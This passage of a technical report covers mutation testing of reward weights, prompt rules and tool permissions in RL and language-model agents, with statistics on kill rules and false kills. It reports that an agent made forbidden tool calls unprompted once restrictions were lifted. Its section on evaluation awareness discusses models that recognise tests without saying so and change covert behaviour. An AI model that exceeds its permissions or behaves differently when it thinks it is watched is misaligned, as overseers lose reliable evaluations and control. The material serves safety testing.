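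This shortcut is riskier for weight coverage than for finding dangerous scenarios. The scenarios most likely to kill mutants are those near a tie, where moving another car by ten centimetres can change the decision. Averaging over neighbouring scenarios would blur those differences.

Repeated runs also can't correct an error that the simulator makes every time. Sorokin and colleagues ran a lane-keeping system on the same road in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in one and left it in the other two. When they searched for failures with a single simulator, only 47% of the failures they found also occurred in all the others. Searching with two simulators together raised this to 70%. A weight's effect on a car could also depend on the simulator, so an important kill is worth repeating in a second simulator.

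### How many runs does a comparison need?

Suppose the original car breaks a safety rule in 1% of runs of a scenario, and deleting a penalty raises this to 2%. In 100 runs of each version, the tester would expect one violation from the original and two from the mutant, which is far too few to tell the versions apart.

The usual calculation starts with two choices. The tester accepts a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The second figure is the test's *power*. In a test that looks for a difference in either direction, these choices give the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 from the normal distribution. With violation rates p and q, the calculation is:

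```
runs per version  ≈  (1.96 + 0.84)² * [p(1 - p) + q(1 - q)] / (q - p)²
                  =  7.84 * (0.0099 + 0.0196) / 0.0001
                  ≈  2,300
```

The tester would expect about 23 violations from the original and 46 from the mutant. Those results would give an estimated increase of 1 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 1.7. At this rate, the 2019 experiment would have taken nearly a million simulations instead of 430.

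Larger differences need far fewer runs, and so do measurements that carry more information than a yes or no:

| Difference to detect | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| Violations rise from 1% to 2% | 2,300 |
| Violations rise from 10% to 20% | 200 |
| Violations rise from 1% to 10% | 100 |
| Average distance falls by half a standard deviation | 63 |

If the smallest distance to a cyclist averages 2 metres with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres, the last row corresponds to a 15-centimetre drop in that average. The tester could detect this with 63 runs of each version, even if neither version ever hits anyone. But distance is a substitute for the violation rate, and changing a weight might affect only the rare runs in which something goes wrong.

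With enough runs, a test can also detect differences too small to matter. About 14,000 runs of each version would be enough to detect a one-centimetre change in that average distance. The tester should therefore report the size of the difference, called the *effect size*, as well as whether the test detected one. A common measure is Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The 15-centimetre change has a d of 0.5, and the one-centimetre change about 0.03.

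### Three kill rules for retrained agents

Researchers who apply mutation testing to reinforcement learning have to allow for variation between training runs as well as within them. In earlier work, Lu and colleagues divided the mutant's average reward by the original's and counted the mutant as killed if the ratio fell below 0.8. They used only one trained agent of each kind, so an unlucky seed alone could produce a kill.

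Tambon and colleagues compared three rules on two tasks, balancing the pole and landing a spacecraft. They used three training algorithms, PPO, A2C and DQN, and trained 20 agents for each version:

- **Ratio:** pair each mutant with an original agent, and count a kill if the mutant earns less than 90% of the original's reward in at least 80% of the pairs.
- **Statistical test:** compare the 20 mutants' rewards with the 20 originals' rewards. The rule comes from DeepCrime, a mutation tool for deep learning, which requires a p-value below 0.05 and an effect size of at least 0.5. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the mutation had no effect.
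- **Distance:** repeatedly draw samples of ten agents, and test whether mutants differ from originals more than originals differ from each other. The measure is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1.

With PPO and A2C, the ratio rule killed 27 of 48 mutants, the statistical test 33 and the distance rule 40. In Tambon and colleagues' detailed results, the statistical test killed more mutants than the ratio rule in three of the six settings, the same number in two, and fewer in landing with DQN. However, they write that it killed more in every setting except landing with DQN.

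Some of the distance rule's extra kills, though treated as an improvement, could be false. In one case, PPO agents were trained to balance a pole with a mutation that left out the final state of each attempt. The mutant earned less than 90% of the original's reward in only one of 20 pairs, yet the distance rule counted a kill. All 20 original agents scored 500, so even one poor mutant would have stood out. But one failed training run among 20 mutants, against none among 20 originals, is very weak evidence that the mutation caused the failure.

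The distance rule also draws its samples repeatedly from the same 20 agents, so the samples overlap. A test that treats them as independent can make a difference that arose by chance look highly significant. The best check would be to train another 20 agents on the original reward and see whether the rule kills them too.

The mutation closest to changing an objective added random noise to the reward. The ratio rule killed it in none of the six settings, the statistical test in one, and the distance rule in two. On the landing task with DQN, the noisy mutant earned less than 90% of the original's reward in 60% of the pairs, but no rule killed it.

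The variation between unchanged agents explains why. The original DQN agents averaged a reward of 155 on this task, with a standard deviation of 84. If their rewards roughly follow a bell curve, one unchanged agent would earn less than 90% of another's reward in nearly half of all pairs, so chance alone would produce a figure not far from 60%. The single-pair rule of Lu and colleagues would wrongly count an unchanged DQN agent as killed about four times in ten.

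Other mutations had such large effects that the rule hardly mattered. Six of the 12, including one that prevented the agent's view of its surroundings from ever updating, were killed in every test environment that Tambon and colleagues generated.

A mutant may also survive because too few agents were trained to detect its effect. With 20 agents per version, a standard test detects a difference of half a standard deviation only about a third of the time. Tambon and colleagues put mutants whose tests had too little statistical power in the same category as survivors. For weight coverage it would be better to report them separately, because an inconclusive result requires more training runs rather than a new scenario. The self-play driving policies took 8 to 10 days each to train, so using 20 policies per version would increase the training time for 42 mutants from about a year to more than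 20 years.

Running the same agents for longer does not replace training more agents with different seeds. If a tester trains one original and one mutant and runs each for 10,000 episodes, a statistical test can establish very precisely that these two agents differ. But with only one agent of each kind, the test can't show whether the changed weight or the seed caused the difference.

### Scoring a mutant by its own reward

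A statistical test can't correct for a bad choice of measurement. Suppose a mutant halves every weight in the reward and training happens to produce the same policy. If the tester scores each agent by the reward it trained on, the mutant earns half as much as the original in every pair. The mutant would count as killed under both the ratio rule and the statistical test, and more runs would make this wrong result look more certain.

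Scoring by the mutated reward can also reverse the result. Suppose the walking robot in the earlier example, which scored 10 − 4 = 6, moves twice as jerkily without the penalty. By the mutated reward it scores 10 and appears to have improved, but by the original reward it scores 10 − 8 = 2.

Scoring both agents with the original weights removes these errors but can still hide a change. A mutant that earned 12 for following commands and lost 6 for jerkiness would also score 6. Comparing each term separately would show both differences.

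The ratio rule can also give the wrong result when totals are negative, as they often are when an objective consists mainly of penalties. If the original agent scores −100 and the mutant −200, the ratio is 2, so the rule treats the worse agent as a survivor.

### Counting successes and failures

Thomas and colleagues avoided these problems in *muPRL* by counting how often each agent succeeds at its task. Their procedure works like this:

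1. Train ten original agents and ten mutants, using the same ten seeds for both, so that the two agents in each pair meet the same sequence of training situations.
2. Run both agents in a pair on a set of test situations and count their successes and failures.
3. Use Fisher's exact test, a statistical test for small counts, to decide whether the two agents differ.
4. Discard every pair in which the original fails more often than the mutant.
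5. Count the mutant as killed if at least half of the remaining pairs differ significantly.

With 50 test situations and an original agent that never fails, the mutant has to fail at least six times for the difference to be significant. Five failures give a p-value of 0.056, just above the limit of 0.05.

The fourth step makes sense for imitating programming faults, because a change that improves the agent isn't much of a fault. But it would be wrong for weight coverage. If deleting a comfort penalty helped a car reach its destination more often, that would be good evidence that the penalty affects the car's behaviour.

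Discarding pairs can also produce false kills. Suppose a mutation has no effect, but training is so variable that six of the ten pairs differ significantly, three in each direction. The tester discards the five pairs in which the original is weaker, including three of those six. Three of the remaining five pairs differ significantly, which is more than half, so the mutant counts as killed.

Thomas and colleagues checked their Fisher's test results on 1,700 mutant agents against bootstrap sampling, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data. The two methods agreed 88% of the time. In 65% of the disagreements, the mutant was killed under Fisher's test but not under bootstrap sampling. Thomas and colleagues interpret this as evidence that Fisher's test has greater statistical power, but the same pattern would appear if it produced more false kills.

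One study derived 15 mutation operators from real faults and implemented the eight that work across different tasks. Of those it left out, one makes the reward rarer and another changes its overall scale. Making a reward rarer requires knowing how the developer wrote it, so that operator can't be applied across tasks. The only reward operator the study implemented changes the discount factor. None of the 15 changes the weight of a single term, so a tester would need to write such an operator separately for each reward function.

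To see whether the mutation score reflects the quality of the tests, they compared a weak and a strong set of test situations on four tasks. These are the average scores:

| Task | Training algorithm | Weak tests | Strong tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | DQN | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Balancing a pole | PPO | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Landing a spacecraft | PPO | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| Landing a spacecraft | DQN | 0.31 | 0.77 |
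| Parking a car | SAC | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Parking a car | TQC | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Controlling a humanoid robot | SAC | 0.00 | 0.17 |
| Controlling a humanoid robot | TQC | 0.05 | 0.10 |

The strong tests scored higher in every case. By contrast, with the mutants of Tambon and colleagues, the strong tests never had a meaningful advantage on the two tasks where Thomas and colleagues could make the comparison. On the landing task with DQN, the weak tests scored higher, 1.0 against 0.82.

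The two sets were extremely different, however. For the weak set, Thomas and colleagues chose the 50 situations out of 200 that the original agent handled most comfortably. For the strong set, they trained a neural network to predict where each mutant would fail and used it to help choose 100 situations. The results show that the score can separate very easy tests from targeted ones, but two ordinary driving suites would probably differ much less.

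### False kills add up

Suppose an unchanged agent departs from its reference behaviour in 10% of runs. A tester might run each mutant three times and count a kill if at least two runs depart from the reference, a kind of majority vote that is also common with language models. The chance of a false kill in one test is:

```
3 * 0.1² * 0.9  +  0.1³  =  0.027 + 0.001  =  0.028
```

With a false kill rate of 2.8% per test, the chance of at least one false kill in 50 independent tests is 1 − 0.972^50, or about 76%. The vote also misses many real effects. If a mutant departs from the reference in 20% of runs, twice as often as the original, the vote kills it only about 10% of the time.

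Weight coverage is especially vulnerable to false kills because a single kill is enough to count a weight as covered. With seven mutants per weight and ten scenarios, each weight gets 70 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of a false kill and the tests are independent, a weight with no effect has a 97% chance of appearing covered.

One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. In a study the size of the 2019 one, with 420 tests, each p-value would have to be below 0.05/420, or about 0.0001. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would then take about 177 runs per version instead of 63, and the whole study would take about 76,000 simulations.

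Screening first takes far fewer simulations, about 3,300 in total. The tester could run every version five times on every scenario, which takes 2,150 simulations, and pick the most promising mutant and scenario for each weight. Only these six comparisons need a proper test, with about 97 new runs each of the original and the mutant. The new runs are essential because the screening results partly reflect luck, as did the lowest of 100 noisy distances that the search picked. Screening may pick the wrong scenario and leave uncovered a weight that a fuller study would have covered.

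### Control runs

These calculations assume that the tester knows how often the oracle reports a false difference. A *control run* measures this by comparing the unchanged agent with itself, using the same scenarios, number of runs and kill rule as for the mutants. If 12 of 100 such comparisons end in a kill, the rule's false-kill rate is probably higher than an intended 5%.

Controls can reveal problems that the statistics don't account for. Suppose a tester runs the original car on Monday and all the mutants on Tuesday, when other programs are slowing the computer down. Steering commands arrive later on Tuesday, so every mutant turns slightly wide, and the statistical test finds a highly significant difference for every weight. Running the original car again on Tuesday would expose the mistake, and mixing original and mutant runs throughout both days would prevent it.

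For retrained policies, the control has to be a new group of agents trained on the original reward with new seeds. Rerunning the first group would measure only the variation between episodes. The control group requires as much training as one more mutant, and it can be reused for every weight.

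## What could be mutated in a language-model agent?

A language-model agent is a language model that can call tools, such as a database search or a booking system. It chooses its next step by generating text, without adding up weighted scores for safety and helpfulness. A tester who wants to make mutants of such an agent has three things to change instead:

| What the tester changes | Example of a mutant | Retraining needed? |
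|---|---|---|
| A weight in the reward used for training | Harmful content no longer lowers the reward | Yes |
| A written rule in the prompt | The prompt no longer tells the agent to confirm before cancelling an order | No |
| A tool permission | The agent that answers questions can now change bookings too | No |

Only the first of these is a number. A permission is either granted or not, so it has only one other value to try, like a condition in MC/DC. A written rule is harder to test, because a tester can delete it, reverse it or weaken it in many different ways.

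### Rewards that combine safety and helpfulness

Changing a reward after training has no effect on a frozen policy, so every mutant of this kind has to be trained. The weights are often easy to find, though. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) describes how OpenAI combined safety rules with a reward model that scored only helpfulness. A second language model checks each response for particular features, and the total looks like this:

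```
reward = helpfulness score
         + w1 * (short apology)
         + w2 * (judgemental language)
         + w3 * (disallowed content)
```

The researchers fit these weights instead of choosing them by hand. For a request that the model should refuse, they rank a short apology and refusal highest, a judgemental refusal lower and disallowed content lowest, then look for weights that reproduce this order. A tester could therefore delete a term by setting w2 to 0, which isolates the effect of that weight, or by removing the feature and refitting the other weights. Refitting shows what the developers would have had without the rule, but the remaining weights may grow to compensate.

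*Safe RLHF* (2023) keeps helpfulness and harm apart. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and here one model learns to score helpfulness and another learns to score harm. Training tries to make the average helpfulness as high as possible while keeping the average harm at or below a limit, d. It does this by maximising:

```
helpfulness - λ * (harm - d)
```

Here training keeps adjusting λ, the weight on harm, raising it when harm is above the limit and lowering it when harm is below. If a tester starts training with λ ten times as large, harm drops below the limit and λ comes down again, so the mutant may end up much like the original even if the harm term matters a great deal. A tester would do better to change d, which the developers did choose, or to hold λ fixed. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty, which a tester could multiply like any other weight.

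Many newer rewards use a rubric, a list of criteria written for one prompt. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), each criterion has a weight and a category, and safety checks belong to the "Essential" category. Such a system has no single safety weight, so a mutation operator would have to change every safety criterion in every rubric.

The formula in *MetaRubric* (2026) also rescales the result. In the simplest case, the reward is the total weight of the criteria that a response meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. Doubling every weight therefore doesn't change the reward, which avoids the training problems that a change in reward scale can cause. But deleting one criterion makes the others count for more. If a safety criterion has a weight of 5 and two others have weights of 3 and 2, a response that fails only on safety scores 0.5, but it scores 1 if the safety criterion is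 deleted.

### What retraining has shown so far

The experiment closest to weight mutation is in *Towards Multi-modal Multi-turn Safety* (2026), which trains a model on a safety reward plus a helpfulness reward multiplied by 0, 0.1, 1, 10 or infinity. Only the ratio between the two rewards' weights matters to an ideal learner, so multiplying by 0 removes the influence of helpfulness and multiplying by infinity removes that of safety. Too much weight on helpfulness made the model worse at staying safe over a long conversation.

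Other experiments only delete terms from the objective. When *SafeCap* (2026) removed the direct safety reward from the training of an image-reading model, safety fell by 5.31 and 6.49 percentage points in two settings and by 1.81 in a third. Removing a reward for image captions also lowered safety, by 1.08 to 2.53 points, so a term can affect more than its name suggests.

In *SafeDojo* (2026), a robot model had to complete tasks without hitting obstacles. Removing the safety constraint reduced the share of tasks it completed, because collisions blocked its movements and knocked objects out of place. In *SafeMCP* (2026), which trains a model to protect tool-using agents, replacing one reward with a simpler one cut the score on harmless requests from 0.69 to 0.59. The score for harmful behaviour stayed at 0.19, so a tester who measured only harm would have missed the effect.

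*RUBAS* (2026) compares two ways of weighting a safety rubric for agents: having a language model choose new weights for each task, and using the same fixed weights for every task. Across three models, safety scores differed by only 0.1 to 3.0 points. This is weak evidence that the weights don't matter, because both sets were meant to be sensible, so switching between them is more like multiplying a weight by 1.1 than deleting it. Differences this small could also come from chance variation in training.

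### Deleting one written rule

Rules in a prompt are much easier to mutate, because the tester only has to edit a text file and run the agent again. Even a small edit can have a large effect. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an experiment in which one added sentence raised the share of agents making a particular choice from 4.2% to 91.4%.

Often, though, nothing happens. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Verdict Without the Rule*, studied language models that judge whether a case complies with a regulation. They used five open models and 20 areas of regulation and platform policy, and kept the case the same while changing the rule in three ways:

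| Change to the rule | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Delete it | 5.3% |
| Turn "must" into "must not" | 7.0% |
| Replace it with a rule from another area | 8.2% |

The four general-purpose models were right about 90% of the time with the rule, and deleting it changed their accuracy by less than four percentage points. In most cases, the models could apparently reach the verdict from the facts and what they had learned in training. This is the overlap problem from the van example, where training acts as the second penalty. The fifth model, built as a safety filter, answered "compliant" almost every time, whatever the rule was.

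Sadhu and colleagues then looked at the cases each model got right with the rule and wrong without it, which numbered between 94 and 187 for each general-purpose model. The models followed the rule closely in these cases. Deletion changes the verdict in them by definition, so only the other two mutations provide evidence of this. Still, the finding suggests that a suite of easy cases would fail to cover a rule even if the rule decides the hard ones.

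These models give verdicts but don't act. *Cortex* (Giampieri, 2026) tests rules for an agent that writes software. Its tool, also called Cortex, removes one item of guidance at a time, runs the agent several times with and without it, and records whether the text ever reached the model. Some guidance sits in files that the agent has to open, and the agent never opened one kind in the 198 attempts where it was available. Deleting text that the model never reads reveals nothing about the advice in it, because the deletion fails reachability, the first condition for a kill.

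As a control, Giampieri also measured the same guidance twice on the same tasks, and the success rates differed by 3.3 points. Another test produced a false kill, in this report's terms. The tool kept a useless item that the agent had never opened, because two tasks happened to succeed less often without it.

The results also depended on the model. On tasks that tested a project's conventions, one set of guidance raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate by 66.7 points but the stronger Claude Sonnet 5's by only 5.6, because Sonnet already followed most of the conventions. After the switch to Sonnet, the tool marked two of the four items as removable. A tester who has shown that a rule matters should therefore repeat the test whenever the model changes.

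Deleting a rule also shortens the prompt, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns could itself affect the agent. To control for length, the tester can replace the rule with an irrelevant sentence of the same length. Another control is to reword the rule. *AgentAssay* (2026), whose mutation operators include dropping an instruction, argues that a good agent should withstand synonyms and reordering but react to a missing instruction. If rewording a rule changes the agent's behaviour as much as deleting it does, the loss of the rule's meaning probably didn't cause the change seen after deletion.

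As with driving, the oracle has to measure what the rule is meant to affect. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) varied how two agents received a project's instructions and found no measurable effect on whether their code was correct. But in the one project whose instructions warned that its tests were resource-intensive, the agents ran the full test suite less often when they had more of the instructions.

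### Writing a faulty prompt on purpose

Rehan (2026), in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)*, used prompt mutants for their traditional purpose, checking whether tests catch mistakes. A language model rewrote the prompts of four agents so that each contained a plausible fault, such as letting a customer-service agent act without verifying who the customer is. Before running the tests, Rehan used a separate check to confirm that the fault had changed the agent's behaviour. If it hadn't after five attempts, Rehan left the mutant out of the score, which excluded about 13% of the intended faults.

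The tests killed between 86% and 100% of the remaining mutants for the first version of each agent. One surviving mutant let a data-analysis agent invent numbers, and another let an agent that handles computer outages skip looking up the official procedure. Both revealed missing tests, and the tests for the second version caught both.

The excluded mutants may deserve more attention than they got. If the agent is prompted to skip the identity check but does it anyway, something else is causing the check, and the designers might want to know what. Rehan acknowledges that excluding these mutants may make the tests look better than they are. The scores could also include false kills, because a single failed test counted as a kill and each test ran only once.

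### Fourteen ways to change a workflow

A written rule works only if the model follows it, whereas software outside the model can enforce a permission. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites a system that turned written rules into software checks and reached 88.3% compliance, compared with 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. The largest mutation study of language-model agents found the weakest tests for permissions.

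In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) studied systems in which several agents share the work. In one system, the first agent receives each customer and hands them over to either an agent that answers questions or one that changes seat bookings. Each of these two agents may use only one tool. Four restrictions stop agents from using the wrong tools, so the question-answering agent can't change anyone's seat.

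Kahani and Bagherzadeh used 14 operators to make 1,084 mutants of ten workflows and ran them on gpt-4.1-mini, a small and now old model, for a total of 29,601 runs. The operators changed handoffs, tools, permissions and instructions, but no numerical weights. The results therefore show whether tests detect changes to an agent's structure, but can't show whether a safety term in a reward has enough weight.

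They decided whether a test killed a mutant in three ways:

- **Coordination:** the mutant uses different tools, makes different handoffs or triggers different restrictions.
- **Outcome:** the mutant takes its steps in a different order, or refuses a task that the original completes (or the reverse).
- **Forbidden call:** the mutant succeeds in using a tool that the original workflow forbids to that agent.

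Each test ran three times on the original and three times on the mutant. A mutant counted as killed if at least two of its runs differed from the original's usual behavior or, under the third criterion, included a forbidden call.

The tests come from a list of everything in a workflow that a test could exercise: reaching each agent, using each permitted tool, making each handoff and attempting each forbidden call. The customer-service workflow has 13 such items, and all ten workflows together have 403. A language model wrote one request for each item. The full suite uses every request, and three smaller suites represent common ways of testing. The "developer" suite covers agents within two handoffs of the start and their permitted tools. The "task" suite has, for each agent, one request to reach it and one to use a tool, if it has any. The "random" suite is a 10% sample.

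| Suite | Coordination | Outcome | Forbidden call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 0.717 | 0.725 | 0.559 |
| Task | 0.560 | 0.563 | 0.503 |
| Random | 0.488 | 0.506 | 0.401 |
| Full | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Here are the outcome scores for each operator:

| Change | Mutants | Developer | Task | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a handoff | 40 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Send a handoff to another agent | 96 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
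| Reverse a handoff | 36 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Add a handoff | 120 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Remove a permitted tool | 63 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Swap a permitted tool for another | 157 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Make a tool fail | 80 | 0.73 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Rename a tool | 45 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Turn a restriction into a permission | 126 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Turn a permission into a restriction | 63 | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
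| Remove a restriction | 126 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Remove an agent | 38 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Swap two agents' instructions | 47 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Clear an agent's instructions | 47 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.27 |

Kahani and Bagherzadeh call removed restrictions the hardest change to detect. This is true for the developer and task suites, but the random suite was even worse at detecting failing tools. Cleared instructions were also hard to detect, which fits Sadhu and colleagues' finding that models often reach the same answer without the rule.

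### Why permitted requests miss a missing restriction

A restriction affects a run only if the agent tries to do what it forbids. If a customer asks how many bags they can bring, the question-answering agent looks up the answer and never tries to change a seat, so the run is the same with or without a restriction on changing seats. Similarly, the speeding penalty had no effect when every candidate path stayed within the limit. Removing a permission, however, makes some ordinary task fail, so the test detects the change.

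*Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) found the same pattern in a single agent. Removing a layer of code that approved the agent's actions did not change the share of tasks the agent completed, but it broke the policy more often, even though the policy was still in its prompt.

Kahani and Bagherzadeh are inconsistent about what removing a restriction does. They attribute the operator's low scores to agents seldom trying a forbidden action even once it is allowed. Elsewhere they say that the tool stays unavailable unless the mutant also gains a permission, and none of these 126 mutants produced a forbidden call. The scores of 0.19 to 0.28 therefore measure how often the suites detected some other difference, such as a change in the steps or a refusal.

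The forbidden-call scores are better evidence about safety. They come from 177 mutants, of which 116 turned a restriction into a permission and 61 replaced a permitted tool with a forbidden one. The developer suite killed 99 of the 177. Even if those included all 61 tool swaps, at least 38 of the 116 lifted restrictions led to a forbidden call. According to Kahani and Bagherzadeh, no test in this suite requests a forbidden action, so gpt-4.1-mini made these calls without being asked to.

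A more careful model would attempt fewer forbidden calls, so the suite's score would fall. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that the smaller suites would score zero with a model that never attempted a forbidden action on its own. A missing restriction is therefore harder to notice when the model behaves better, until a request provokes the forbidden call. To check only whether the restriction works, the tester can leave the model out and have a script attempt the call directly.

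### Why the full suite scores 1.000

The full suite has a perfect score because Kahani and Bagherzadeh counted a mutant as killable only if at least one of the suite's 403 requests killed it. They acknowledge this and use the suite as a reference point. Out of all 1,084 mutants, the suite killed 983 (91%) by the coordination criterion and 1,010 (93%) by the outcome criterion.

The excluded mutants may be equivalent to the original, or the requests may have been too weak to reveal the difference. For example, 26 of the 126 restriction removals did not change the outcome of any request.

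The comparison between suites also mixes the effects of test content and suite size. The full suite is about ten times as large as the random one, so some of its lead probably comes from size alone. A 10% sample should contain about 25 requests for forbidden actions, since 248 of the 403 requests are of this kind, yet Kahani and Bagherzadeh write that only the full suite contains any. A random suite as large as the developer suite would have made a fairer comparison.

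Chance may also have added some kills. The study has no control run of the original against itself, and requiring a majority of three runs gives only weak protection against false kills, as the earlier calculation showed. The outcome criterion is especially vulnerable because it compares the order of steps. If an unchanged agent did two lookups in either order with equal probability, at least two of its three runs would differ from its own reference half the time. The full suite also came first and the random suite last in a smaller pilot study, so the overall ranking is more reliable than the individual scores.

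### When the model suspects a test

A language model may notice that its situation looks artificial, whereas a self-driving car's planner can't tell a simulator from a road. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of runs, the model considered whether it was being evaluated.

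A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's audits of the same model. Investigators examined the model's internal activity as well as its text, and linked awareness of a test to a specific choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

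*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. The size of the effect varied across the experiments reviewed in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). In one, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models took covert actions. In another, with open-weight models, doing so had at most a small effect on their answers.

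For mutation testing, the danger is that recognition hides the difference between the original and the mutant. Suppose a prompt tells an agent never to send customer data outside the company. These invented figures show how often the agent does so anyway:

| | With the rule | Without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| In tests | 0% | 0.5% |
| In real use | 1% | 8% |

In tests the agent is careful with or without the rule, so the mutant will probably survive and the rule will look unnecessary. In real use, deleting the rule would cause seven more leaks per hundred opportunities. A control run can't reveal this because it uses the same test conditions. Tests can also make the rule look more necessary than it is, if the agent ignores risks it believes are simulated and the rule restrains it only in tests.

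Some mutants probably make an agent more likely to recognize that it is being tested. A prompt that says an agent must not verify a customer's identity looks odd, and so does a customer's request for the question-answering agent to change a seat with a tool it isn't allowed to use. Requests like the customer's expose missing restrictions most reliably.

Discarding the runs in which a model mentions a test can miss runs in which it recognizes the test without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. More realistic tests are a better remedy. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a test environment that imitates a coding agent's work inside an AI company. Models in that environment considered much less often that they might be under test. A tester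 could delete the same rule in a plain environment and a realistic one. If the deletion has a much larger effect in one than in the other, the plain test is a poor guide to the rule's effect in real use.

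## Can a term's influence be measured without making mutants?

Training a new policy for every mutant can take weeks or longer, so testers may want other evidence that a term matters. They can estimate each term's future contribution separately, turn a term into a limit, test whether an agent's weights are correct, or estimate effects from recorded runs.

### A separate value for each term

Many reinforcement learning agents estimate the total reward that will follow each action and choose the action with the highest estimate. A single total doesn't show what made one action better than another. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues trained agents to keep a separate estimate for each term of the reward, so that the estimates add up to the usual total (*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, 2019).

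Suppose a car can wait behind a parked van or squeeze past it:

| Term | Wait | Squeeze past | Advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision risk | −1 | −13 | 12 |
| Closeness | −2 | −6 | 4 |
| Comfort | −1 | −4 | 3 |
| Delay | −16 | −3 | −13 |
| Fuel | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | −23 | −28 | 5 |

The car waits. To explain why, Juozapaitis and colleagues look for the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, which here total 14. Collision risk contributes only 12, but adding closeness brings the sum to 16, so these two advantages form the positive half of a *minimal sufficient explanation*. The negative half is delay, which shows why both advantages are necessary, because its 13 would outweigh collision risk alone.

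The last column also contains the numbers used in the flip condition. Deleting the collision term turns the lead of 5 into a deficit of 7, so the car would squeeze past. Deleting closeness leaves a lead of 1, because comfort also favours waiting. So a term can be part of the explanation even if deleting it wouldn't change the decision. Deleting both closeness and comfort produces a deficit of 2, which the tester can find by subtraction, without running a mutant.

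These calculations assume that the agent keeps following its current policy after this one decision. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) warn in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* that the estimates don't predict what a policy would do after retraining with different weights.

MacGlashan and colleagues extended the method to continuous actions, such as steering angles. Their measure, *influence*, is how much the agent's preferred adjustment to its action changes when one term is left out of the total. Even a large term has little influence if its value is nearly the same for every action, as with the speeding penalty that all the candidate paths incurred. In one run of a simulated two-legged robot, the reward for moving forward had more influence than the penalty for falling except at two points, when the robot was in danger of falling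 into a pit and when it could no longer move forward. Averaging influence over the whole run would make the falling penalty look unimportant.

Decomposition can also reveal that the wrong terms have the most influence on an agent's decisions. When Juozapaitis and colleagues trained agents to land a spacecraft, the terms added to guide learning, such as those for speed and distance from the landing pad, almost entirely determined the decisions, while the rewards for landing safely and not crashing hardly mattered.

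The estimates can be wrong, however. An earlier method, HRA, learned each estimate as if the agent would then pursue that term alone. In a grid world, an HRA agent next to a treasure chest kept walking into a wall, because its estimate for gold included gold that the agent could still collect elsewhere first. Juozapaitis and colleagues instead base every estimate on the action that is best overall, and prove that this gives the correct values when the agent stores them in a table. The proof doesn't cover neural networks. MacGlashan and colleagues found that their network sometimes predicted a positive value for crashing, which could only lose points.

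The tester also needs a reward that is already split into terms. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to split an existing reward function by rewriting its code. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits each term's value according to when it arises. In the van example, this could show whether the collision risk comes in the next two seconds or much later in the drive.

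### Turning a safety term into a limit

Developers can also set a limit on harm and let training adjust its weight, λ, as in *Safe RLHF*. Researchers call such a weight a *multiplier*, and usually update it after each round of training like this:

```
λ = max(0, λ + step * (harm - limit))
```

Suppose a delivery robot travelling at speed x earns 20x − x² points and has x near misses per thousand trips. Training maximises 20x − x² − λx, and the results depend on the limit:

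| Limit on near misses | Best speed | Points | Final λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 100 | – |
| 12 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 96 | 4 |

When λ is 0, near misses don't count in the objective, so the robot earns as many points as it can. If it also meets the limit, deleting the limit would not improve its result, so the limit is not *binding*. When λ is 4, the limit is binding, and λ is the number of points the robot would gain per unit increase in the limit, for small increases. Raising the limit from 8 to 8.1 would therefore earn it about 0.4 more points. At the optimum, either λ is zero or harm is exactly at the limit, a rule called complementary slackness.

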